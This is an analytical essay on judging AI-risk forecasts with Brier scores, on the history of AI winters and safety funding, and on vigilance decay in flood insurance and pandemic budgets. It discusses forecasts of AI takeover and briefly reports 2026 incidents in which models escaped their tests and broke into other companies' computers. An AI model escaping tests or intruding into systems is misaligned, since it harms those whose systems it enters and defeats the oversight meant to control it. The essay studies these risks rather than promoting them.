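The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

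Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a large blackout before 2030, and Ben gives 80%. The date passes without one. Anna's penalty is 0.2², or 0.04, and Ben's is 0.8², or 0.64. Anna had given this outcome an 80% chance and Ben had given it 20%, so a listener who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Anna by four to one. If there had been such a blackout, the penalties and the odds would have been reversed.

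A critic who says they both cried wolf is ignoring this difference. The critic may want to compare Anna with Carl, who put the chance at 2%. Carl's penalty is only 0.0004, but one miss shifts the odds in his favour by just 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one. Ten such misses would shift them by nearly eight to one if the events were independent.

Anna could also turn out to be the better guide in the long run. If one in five of the events she puts at 20% happens, her average penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Someone who answered "no chance" every time would average 0.20. An institution would therefore be better informed by listening to Anna, even though she would seem to have been wrong four times out of five and the other person would have been right that often.

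The same arithmetic can be applied to Epoch AI's survey, whose respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models during 2025. Their median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Three related questions are far too few to rank anybody, but most of this worried group's penalty came from giving too low a probability to the increase in the weapons rating.

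### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated forecast of recent years, is written as a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its programming, then its research, and become superintelligent during 2027. In one of the two endings people slow the race down, and in the other the machines kill nearly everyone in 2030. The year in the title is when the agents become superintelligent, three years before the catastrophe.

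*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. People took him seriously partly because a scenario he published in August 2021 predicted $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that scenario a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, though the blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*.

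AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, which is different from the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. A forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining half spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, even though there is an 84% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median, the point at which the cumulative chance reaches one half, is the end of 2029.

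When Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model, and reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of doomsday. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them, but concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians very prominently. It also gives the full history of two authors' medians for AGI, some of them reconstructed from other statements.

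| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The newspapers were right that the dates had moved. Kokotajlo's median slipped by about two and a half years in the nine months after publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a test of software repair by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI to be earning $18 billion a year, and it was earning about $20 billion. They also acknowledged an error in a graph published with the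 scenario.

During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance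 of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier penalty of more than 0.92.

These revisions could mean that the forecasters know nothing or that they respond to evidence. One test is whether the revisions are predictable. A forecaster who knows that next year's date will be later than this year's should move it now, so honest revisions should go in both directions. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's do, whereas someone following Platt's rule would only ever move the date later. The size of the swings is less reassuring, because an institution that had tied its safety budget to Kokotajlo's median would have cut the budget in 2025 and rushed to restore it in 2026.

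### The reception of GPT-5

In 2025, more than one group pushed back its expected date for AGI. Wiblin (2026) recounts that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, persuaded many people early that year that AGI was close. By the second half of the year, opinion had moved to dates even later than those common before reasoning models appeared.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, during this change of mood. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Users ran into technical faults, and the company withdrew its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

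Obsolete, the newsletter of the journalist Garrison Lovely, replied that these writers were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas people in 2023 had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Some of the tests also left little room for improvement. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could gain as many points. On a harder test of software repair, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

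METR's measure allows a fairer comparison because it has no ceiling. It gives the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The figure was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The second jump, about 27-fold, was smaller than the first, about 33-fold, and Obsolete accepts that this suggests a relative slowdown. But the second jump took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first, so the doubling time fell from 6.7 months to 6.1. By this measure, progress had become slightly faster.

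The disappointment was real evidence about one company's promises and how the product felt in daily use. It was weak evidence about the pace of the field, and no evidence about whether a more capable system would be safe. Officials in Washington nevertheless cited it against the people they called doomers.

### Whether short timelines cost other people credibility

Lovely interviewed twenty people who study or advocate AI safety for a set of articles MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried that when AGI failed to arrive in 2027, the public would stop listening to everyone concerned about AI safety, including people who had never given a short timeline. She thought this would be unfair to a forecaster who had only called the event 20% likely. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, expected that if 2027 looked normal,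 people would feel that the whole worldview had been proven false. He complained that listeners already assumed he held short timelines, though his argument did not depend on them.

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports similar answers from others. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said the argument "isn't about imminence". Most of those interviewed had moved their predicted dates slightly later over the year. Kokotajlo, whose forecast Toner and Krueger had in mind, thought AI policy was getting worse and blamed officials for drawing dishonest or deranged conclusions from GPT-5.

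Toner and Krueger mostly predicted a loss of credibility, and the evidence that it has happened is thin. The best evidence is the behaviour of those Washington officials, who acted as if one disappointing product had refuted a whole body of concern. But some of them had opposed regulation before GPT-5 came out, so the launch may have given them an argument without changing their minds. The newspaper stories about a postponed doomsday show that journalists report probabilities as firm predictions, but not that readers then trusted Toner or Russell less.

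There is some evidence on the other side. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews explains why he now trusts the people worried about AI much more than he did in 2015, when he was a journalist and dismissed them. He had assumed that if the concern were sound, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would have been preparing for it, but he came to think those institutions were poor at prediction. Matthews now works for the funder Coefficient Giving, so he is not a typical member of the public. Still, Coefficient Giving's planned spending more than doubled in the months after GPT-5. OpenAI's foundation also gave Paul Christiano, a researcher long associated with warnings about AI, a seat on its board and its safety committee.

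None of this isolates the effect of a missed date. Measuring that would require asking the same officials or voters, before and after a well-publicised deadline, how much they trust AI safety researchers, and nobody seems to have done so. One such deadline passes at the end of 2027, so the study could be done then.

### Dated claims that are still open

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, not even the American president, could stop them. He put the chance at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk was about 10% over the next year, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed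 down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the passages the article quotes. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability well below one half.

Other forecasters have deadlines close to his. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance under its own definition. Ege Erdil, an economics-minded AI researcher, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The table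 gives the Brier penalty for each forecast under either outcome.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Penalty if it does not happen | Penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Redwood Research) | early 2027 | 6% | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| Superintelligence without a slowdown (Christiano) | November 2027 | about 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| AI takeover (Christiano) | November 2027 | about 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
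| AIs better than any expert (Erdil) | end of 2028 | about 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| AIs better than any expert (Kokotajlo) | end of 2028 | over 50% | over 0.25 | under 0.25 |
| AI takeover at full speed (Christiano) | November 2029 | about 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If there is no takeover by November 2027, the odds between Christiano, who said 10%, and someone who said 1% will shift towards the lower forecast by only 1.1 to one. The three-year claim is bolder, so if development ran at full speed until November 2029 and nothing happened, the odds should shift towards the person who had said 1% by about two to one.

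Two of Christiano's forecasts apply only if developers do not slow down, and he is urging developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. If they take his advice, nobody will be able to score those forecasts. If 2029 then passed without visible danger after a long pause, that would be equally consistent with his having been right and with there never having been any danger.

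## AI winters and the money for safety work

A field that misses its predictions can lose funding as well as reputation. An AI winter usually begins when researchers promise a sponsor too much. The sponsor loses patience and asks an outsider for an opinion, the outsider writes a damning report, and the sponsor cuts the grants. The researchers who remain become careful about what they promise, and sometimes about what they call their work.

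The roboticist Hans Moravec said his colleagues had led the American defence research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), to expect far more than they could deliver. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. They also had few other sponsors. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency provided the bulk of American support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. At MIT, a project on sharing one computer among many users spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. For most of its history, AI safety work has depended on even fewer sponsors than AI itself.

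### Three retreats

In 1964 the CIA and the other American agencies funding machine translation of Russian set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. It reported in November 1966. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee decided at the outset to ask only whether the work would soon save money or meet a need, not whether it was interesting science. It found no need. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of the editing and production that followed translation, while outside contractors took 65 days or more.

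ALPAC (1966) put past spending on machine translation at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for American research, because the total included computer equipment and unrelated work. The committee also thought $2.5 to $3 million a year reasonable for research in computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer. That was more per year than the agencies had been spending on translation. But people remembered only that machine translation had failed. Substantial American funding for it stopped for about twenty years, and interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The committee did not cause all of this. Georgetown University's project, which it singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963, and the University of Texas project continued until 1975.

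Individuals played a larger part in the British retreat from AI. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which had helped pay for a large AI department at Edinburgh, doubted that the field was delivering what it had promised. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an expert in AI, for an unbiased survey. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered him beforehand. Lighthill earned £491.40 for 39 days' work on the survey.

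Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He saw little value in work that tried to join the two, which he called building robots and which was the speciality of Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh. Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, writes in *Brain boxes* that the Edinburgh department was already quarrelling about administrative duties and access to computers, and that one of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill. Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report, according to Bushell. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines.

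Historians disagree about when the first winter began and how severe it was. Some start it with the ALPAC report in 1966, though the usual dates are 1974 to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it never happened. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Haigh also doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have caused an international collapse. American funding changed separately, because Congress, worried after Vietnam about the military's influence on universities, restricted ARPA to work with a direct military use.

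The membership figures are good evidence that interest grew, but they don't measure funding. Joining a society costs little, so membership can grow while laboratories lose much of their funding. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that the winter gets so much attention because their members later wrote the memoirs. The 1970s were probably a bad time for a handful of expensive projects in a growing field.

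Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the AI bust of the late 1980s. Japan had set aside $850 million for a new generation of intelligent computers, and DARPA had responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. At a conference in 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the military programme would collapse, the start-ups would fail, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects.

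DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards supercomputers. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace human experts had to hire specialists to maintain them. By 1989, the Digital Equipment Corporation, which owned the most celebrated systems, had 59 technical staff maintaining them. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. People who worked on neural networks, the forerunners of today's models, carried on under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

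A sponsor's disappointment is an unreliable measure of research's value. One product of the military programme, a tool for planning transport and supplies, went into use in 1991 and by 1995 had reportedly saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Disappointment is an even worse measure of danger, since ALPAC and Lighthill assessed whether the machines worked, not whether working machines would be safe.

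### Ten men on Lake Como

Some researchers were asking about safety while Lighthill was finishing his survey. From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Michie organised it and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it. The group included John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, and men from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only member from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

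The group's list of dangers resembles recent ones. People might lose control of systems too complex to understand, or lose their freedom by handing decisions over to machines. Political megalomaniacs might use the machines, and democratic majorities might use them to detect and coerce dissenters. Countries might fall into "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group also considered remedies, including state monitoring of large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. Its members then signed a joint conclusion that important social consequences were coming but machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they proposed no action.

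McCarthy said it was too early to speculate. Powell calls this kind of claim disingenuous, since the group speculated freely for five days, and suggests that worry about funding lay behind some of the caution. In April 1971 Michie planned a meeting entirely about threats, with a title that referred to the social responsibility of the researcher. He then learned that Lighthill's survey might cost him his grants. By June 1972 "responsibility" in the title had become "implications", and the agenda included benefits such as computer aids for artists. The timing is consistent with worry about funding, but Michie doesn't give this reason in any letter that Powell cites. McCarthy had a different motive for waiting, since he expected AI itself to help people foresee the consequences of their policies.

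Michie gave the participants a questionnaire, and in 1973 he published answers to it from 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The words had no numbers attached, so people who saw the same level of risk may have chosen different answers. Still, a large minority of respondents were willing to tell a colleague that their profession's work might end with machines in charge.

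The same people thought they had plenty of time. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 answers on timing and reports that the median respondent expected human-level machines in fifty years, or around 2022. Grace knows of no other survey on the arrival of human-level AI from the three decades that followed this one.

Michie tried to keep the discussion going. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little enthusiasm. He tried to arrange further meetings on the Greek island of Spetses for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants for any of them. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. By then he was writing mainly to Balfour about it, and seeking help from historians and politicians because his colleagues had lost interest.

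The winter does not explain the group's inaction, because the group declined to act in June 1972, before Lighthill's report was published and before the cuts that followed it. Most of its members worked in America, outside the reach of the British council, in a field that was about to grow quickly, and they dropped the subject anyway. If lack of money had been the reason, Michie should have stopped first, since he lost the most from Lighthill's report, but he persisted longest.

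The winter may still have done some harm. Michie might have held a meeting on Spetses if his field had been in favour, and researchers whom a government had just called useless had good reason to talk about benefits. But the question didn't return during the boom of the 1980s, when billions of dollars went into AI and no large sponsor seems to have set up a programme on loss of control. The simplest explanation is that researchers thought the danger was fifty years away and left it to their successors.

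### From a few donors to a billion dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first organisation devoted to AI safety, the Singularity Institute, in 2000, when AI was still out of fashion. Its original aim was to build a superhuman AI, but it soon changed to making sure that such an AI would be safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It operated on a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less for much of its first decade, and on one or two million a year in the early 2010s. The investor Peter Thiel was its most important early donor.

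In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangerous technologies. That summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, with more than $1 million of it coming from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, and in 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University for research on technology and security.

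For a few months in 2022 it had a rival, a charitable fund that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, and AI was first on its list of interests. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would ask for theirs back.

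Governments then began funding safety work. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute (since renamed). The United States set up its own institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars. Britain had set aside about twelve times as much as the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

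| Year | Money | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute founded on a small budget | AI was still out of fashion |
| 2015 | $10 million from Musk | Three years of advances in deep learning; Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| 2017 | $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | A program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| 2022 | At least $100 million planned by FTX's fund, for several causes | A boom in cryptocurrencies |
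| 2023 | £100 million from the British government | The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| 2026 | $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving, for all catastrophic risks | AI agents that could work alone for hours |

The expected figures for 2026, including a further $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, dwarf everything before them. They are still only plans, however.

### What the money follows

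Visible harm explains very little of this history. None of the sums in the table followed a disaster caused by AI. The most alarming incidents so far, in which models escaped their tests and broke into other companies' computers, became public in the summer of 2026, after Coefficient Giving had planned to more than double its spending. A disaster might still bring in money, but there hasn't been one to test that.

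Visible AI capability explains government funding for safety work well, but private funding less well. No government had an AI safety institute before ChatGPT, and several had one within eighteen months of its release. But Thiel and others supported the Singularity Institute when there was hardly any capability to see. Deep learning took off in 2012, yet Musk made his gift only after Bostrom's book had persuaded him and other rich readers that AI might be dangerous.

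The beliefs and wealth of a few donors explain most of the rest. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million in a cryptocurrency, roughly ten times the institute's annual spending a decade earlier, though the danger had not grown tenfold. In November 2022, after FTX failed and with shares in Facebook's parent company down by more than half that year, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the part of its work that included AI. So charitable money became scarcer in the same month that AI's abilities became obvious to the public.

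When so much depends on one funder, its staff's beliefs matter. In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly argued that Open Philanthropy had spent years acting on mistaken beliefs. He mainly cited a 2020 report by one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median estimate of about 2050 for the arrival of AI as momentous as the Industrial Revolution. He also cited a study by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him to expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views. He asked whether anyone who expected such AI sooner, and thought it deadlier, had ever controlled substantial sums.

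People who knew the funder's work replied that many of its staff had held such views. They said most of its spending on AI safety was aimed at futures with shorter timelines and higher risks than the published medians, partly because staff thought those futures were easier to influence. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 where speakers close to the funder took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. If these accounts are right, the published reports are an imperfect record of what the funder believed.

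Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, arguing that an organisation can tolerate dissent at its seminars and still spend its money according to the official view. That is a fair point about organisations in general, but Open Philanthropy's grants count somewhat against it here. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more than $10 million between 2016 and 2020, even though MIRI thought the official view was badly wrong. Settling the matter would require checking how many rejected applications failed because they assumed that AI would come soon.

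Deferring to outside forecasters would have left a funder less prepared than Open Philanthropy was, even if Yudkowsky is right about Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022 a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and did not expect a $100 million run until 2030. OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train.

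### Whether another winter would help

Some people who worry about AI would welcome another AI winter. If the danger comes from capable systems, delaying them leaves more years to learn how to control them. Investors would stop paying for enormous training runs, developers would have less reason to rush a model through its tests, and legislators might catch up with the technology. Safety researchers could continue their work in the meantime if they had funding.

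The usual view is that an AI winter would give safety work more time but leave fewer people to do it, because nobody would fund it. Companies look for things to cut in a winter, and work that brings in no revenue is an easy choice. Donors would lose money, and officials would conclude that the people who had warned them about AI were as mistaken as the people who had tried to sell it to them.

The disagreement depends roughly on whether a winter delays dangerous systems enough to make up for the safety workers who leave. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025. If dangerous systems are five years away and the number stays the same, they will put in 5,500 years of work. Suppose a winter doubles the wait to ten years. If half of them leave at once, the total is still 5,500. It rises to 8,250 if only a quarter leave and falls to 2,750 if three quarters do. In general,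 a winter that changes the time left from T to T′ years and the number of workers from W to W′ adds to the total only if T′W′ is greater than TW.

Not all years of work are equally useful. Some tasks take a minimum amount of time however many people work on them. The European Union needed more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and doubling the number of officials would not have halved that time. For tasks like these, a delay is worth more than the calculation suggests, as long as politicians keep working on them when AI is out of the news. For experiments on AI models, a delay may be worth less, because researchers can learn more about dangerous behaviour from systems that are nearly capable of it than from the weaker models they would have during the extra years.

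The earlier winters give the optimists little support. The slump after 1987 delayed AI by about two decades, but for most of that time nobody was paid to use the time for safety work. AI research also slowed less than it appeared to, because neural-network research continued under other names and grew into deep learning. Sponsors who had stopped following AI were poorly placed to notice. A new winter would differ in one important respect, because there are now laws, institutes and a thousand trained people. Whether they would survive it depends largely on whether their funding comes from the same source as funding for AI.

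Much of the money for safety work depends on the value of AI shares, so their fall in late 2026 matters. An index of chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. This was not yet a winter like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when sponsors withdrew because the research had disappointed them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing important mathematics every week, and investors were worried about how companies would finance their data centres and whether the spending would pay off. Two months is also too short for the fall to show up in charities' annual budgets.

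Share prices matter more for safety work than for the pace of research. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving's main donor made his fortune in a technology company that is now spending heavily on AI. A long fall in share prices could therefore shrink safety budgets while developers, who have already bought their chips, keep training models. Safety work would then have less money and no extra time, as happened for a while in November 2022.

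## Vigilance decay in other slow dangers

Substantial spending on AI safety is too recent for anyone to have seen how it changes over a long quiet period. Flood insurance, public health budgets and bank lending have much longer records, which researchers have used to measure how quickly people become less cautious and whether they have good reason to.

### What counts as decay

Vigilance decay is a fall in vigilance caused by time passing without incident rather than by evidence that the danger has shrunk. A fall that follows from such evidence is justified relaxation. For example, villagers who stop buying sandbags because of a new dam upstream are justified in relaxing, but if they stop because nobody remembers the last flood, their vigilance has decayed.

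The distinction is slightly blurred because quiet years are weak evidence of safety. Someone might initially think it equally likely that there is no danger and that there is a 2% chance of disaster each year. Ten quiet years would lower their estimate of the chance of disaster in the coming year only from 1% to 0.9%. If spending should be proportional to risk, this justifies a cut of one tenth. If an institution halved its spending on no other evidence, four fifths of the cut would be due to decay.

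Psychologists study a different lapse, in which one person on watch starts to miss signals. Norman Mackworth published the first well-known experiments in 1948, after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that, but did well again if they rested between half-hour sessions. An institution can staff every watch with rested people and still suffer vigilance decay if it pays for fewer watches. Mackworth's subjects also had 24 jumps an hour to notice, while an institution in a quiet period may have no signals to detect.

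### Flood insurance

American home insurance doesn't cover floods, so owners who want flood coverage buy a separate policy each year. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood, and the danger in a given place changes little from year to year. When purchases rise or fall, the most likely reason is therefore that people's sense of the danger has changed.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) tracked flood insurance policies per person in communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 floods that the president declared disasters. Gallagher controlled for lasting differences between communities and for statewide changes. Policies per person were flat before a flood, then rose above the previous year's level by 8% in the year of the flood and 9% in the year after. They then declined, and after nine years he could no longer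 detect any effect.

This decline was probably unjustified. Officials had barely changed the flood maps since first drawing them, a flood one year did not make a flood the next year less likely, and builders had finished most large flood defences before 1980. When the same community flooded again, purchases rose and fell the same way.

People with perfect memories might have estimated flood risk with Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of floods in n years. If a town has had five floods in fifty years and has a sixth in the fifty-first, the rule gives a 7/53 chance of a flood the next year, or 13.2%. If the fifty-first year had been dry, the chance would be 6/53, or 11.3%. After ten more dry years the two figures would be 11.1% and 9.5%, so the sixth flood would still raise the estimate by a sixth. Gallagher tested a more general version of this rule and found that it predicted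 too small a jump in insurance purchases and too slow a decline. A version in which old floods count for less each year fitted better. If a flood loses a tenth of its weight every year, it has about a third left after ten.

When people who remember a flood move away, a community can lose its memory of the flood even if no individual forgets it. Gallagher calculated that ordinary migration, about 5.5% of a county's people each year, could produce much the same pattern. His direct evidence was mixed. Flood insurance purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with many arrivals did not differ clearly from the rest. Staff turnover could erase an organisation's memory of an accident in the same way.

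Some of the rise in flood insurance purchases after a flood may have been an overreaction, and to that extent the later return to normal was no loss. In dry communities that shared local television stations with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as they did there, even where the two had very different flood histories. Most owners also paid premiums 30–40% higher than the damage the government expected them to suffer, so a household that could afford the repairs might sensibly have dropped its policy. Gallagher still thinks that people who discount old floods probably buy too little insurance.

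*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) followed individual policies from 2001 to 2009. The table compares policies first bought in 2001 with those first bought in 2006, when the total number in force rose by 14.3% after Hurricane Katrina.

| Time since purchase | Bought in 2001, still in force | Bought in 2006, still in force |
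|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73% | 73% |
| 2 years | 49% | 59% |
| 3 years | 39% | 48% |
| 5 years | 29% | too recent |
| 8 years | 20% | too recent |

Over half of the people who bought flood insurance in the year after Katrina had dropped it within about three years. Across all purchase years with long enough follow-up, the median policy lasted two to four years. The median American had lived in the same home for five or six years, so moving explains only some of the cancellations.

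Howard Kunreuther told an insurance conference that many owners cancel their flood insurance after several years without a claim, according to Carrier Management (2013). His own data support this only in part. The largest drop came after one year, which is early for owners to have forgotten why they bought insurance. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that banks require flood insurance when they grant a mortgage but then fail to check that the owner renews it. On average, owners who made a claim in their first year kept their policies no longer than those who did not. Small claims led people to keep their policies longer, but very large ones led them to drop their policies sooner, perhaps because the house was ruined.

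Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, reports that nearly 30% of the policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. This is consistent with the short median, because a count of existing policies includes customers who stayed on from many earlier years and leaves out everyone who cancelled.

### Pandemic budgets

The evidence on pandemics is rougher, because there is no comparison group for a national health budget. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Congress greatly expanded its grants to help states prepare for health emergencies. The main programme received about $940 million in 2002 and about $675 million in 2019, a fall of roughly half after inflation. A similar programme for hospitals shrank from about $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million in 2019. Some of these cuts may have been reasonable, since a state that has equipped a laboratory doesn't need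 to do it again every year. But it still has to pay staff and replace expired medicines.

SARS, a coronavirus that killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003, disappeared within months. By 2016 researchers in Texas had developed a vaccine against it but could not find the money to test it in people. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, opened a permanent epidemic command centre in 2004 and put it to use in January 2020. Taiwan stayed ready through sixteen quiet years, so vigilance does not always decay.

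In December 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funding. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to scale back its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress later replaced some of the funding.

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up an independent watchdog, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, in 2018, partly in response to Ebola. Its report *A World at Risk* (2019) reviewed the advice that expert panels had given after the 2009 influenza pandemic and after Ebola, and found that governments had carried out much of it badly or not at all. It described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments step up their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them when it subsides. It also warned, three months before Covid-19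 appeared, that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

The WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events in 172 countries between 2011 and 2018, so epidemiologists had no quiet period. But in a rich country, the finance minister deciding the budget could have gone through those years without seeing a serious epidemic at home.

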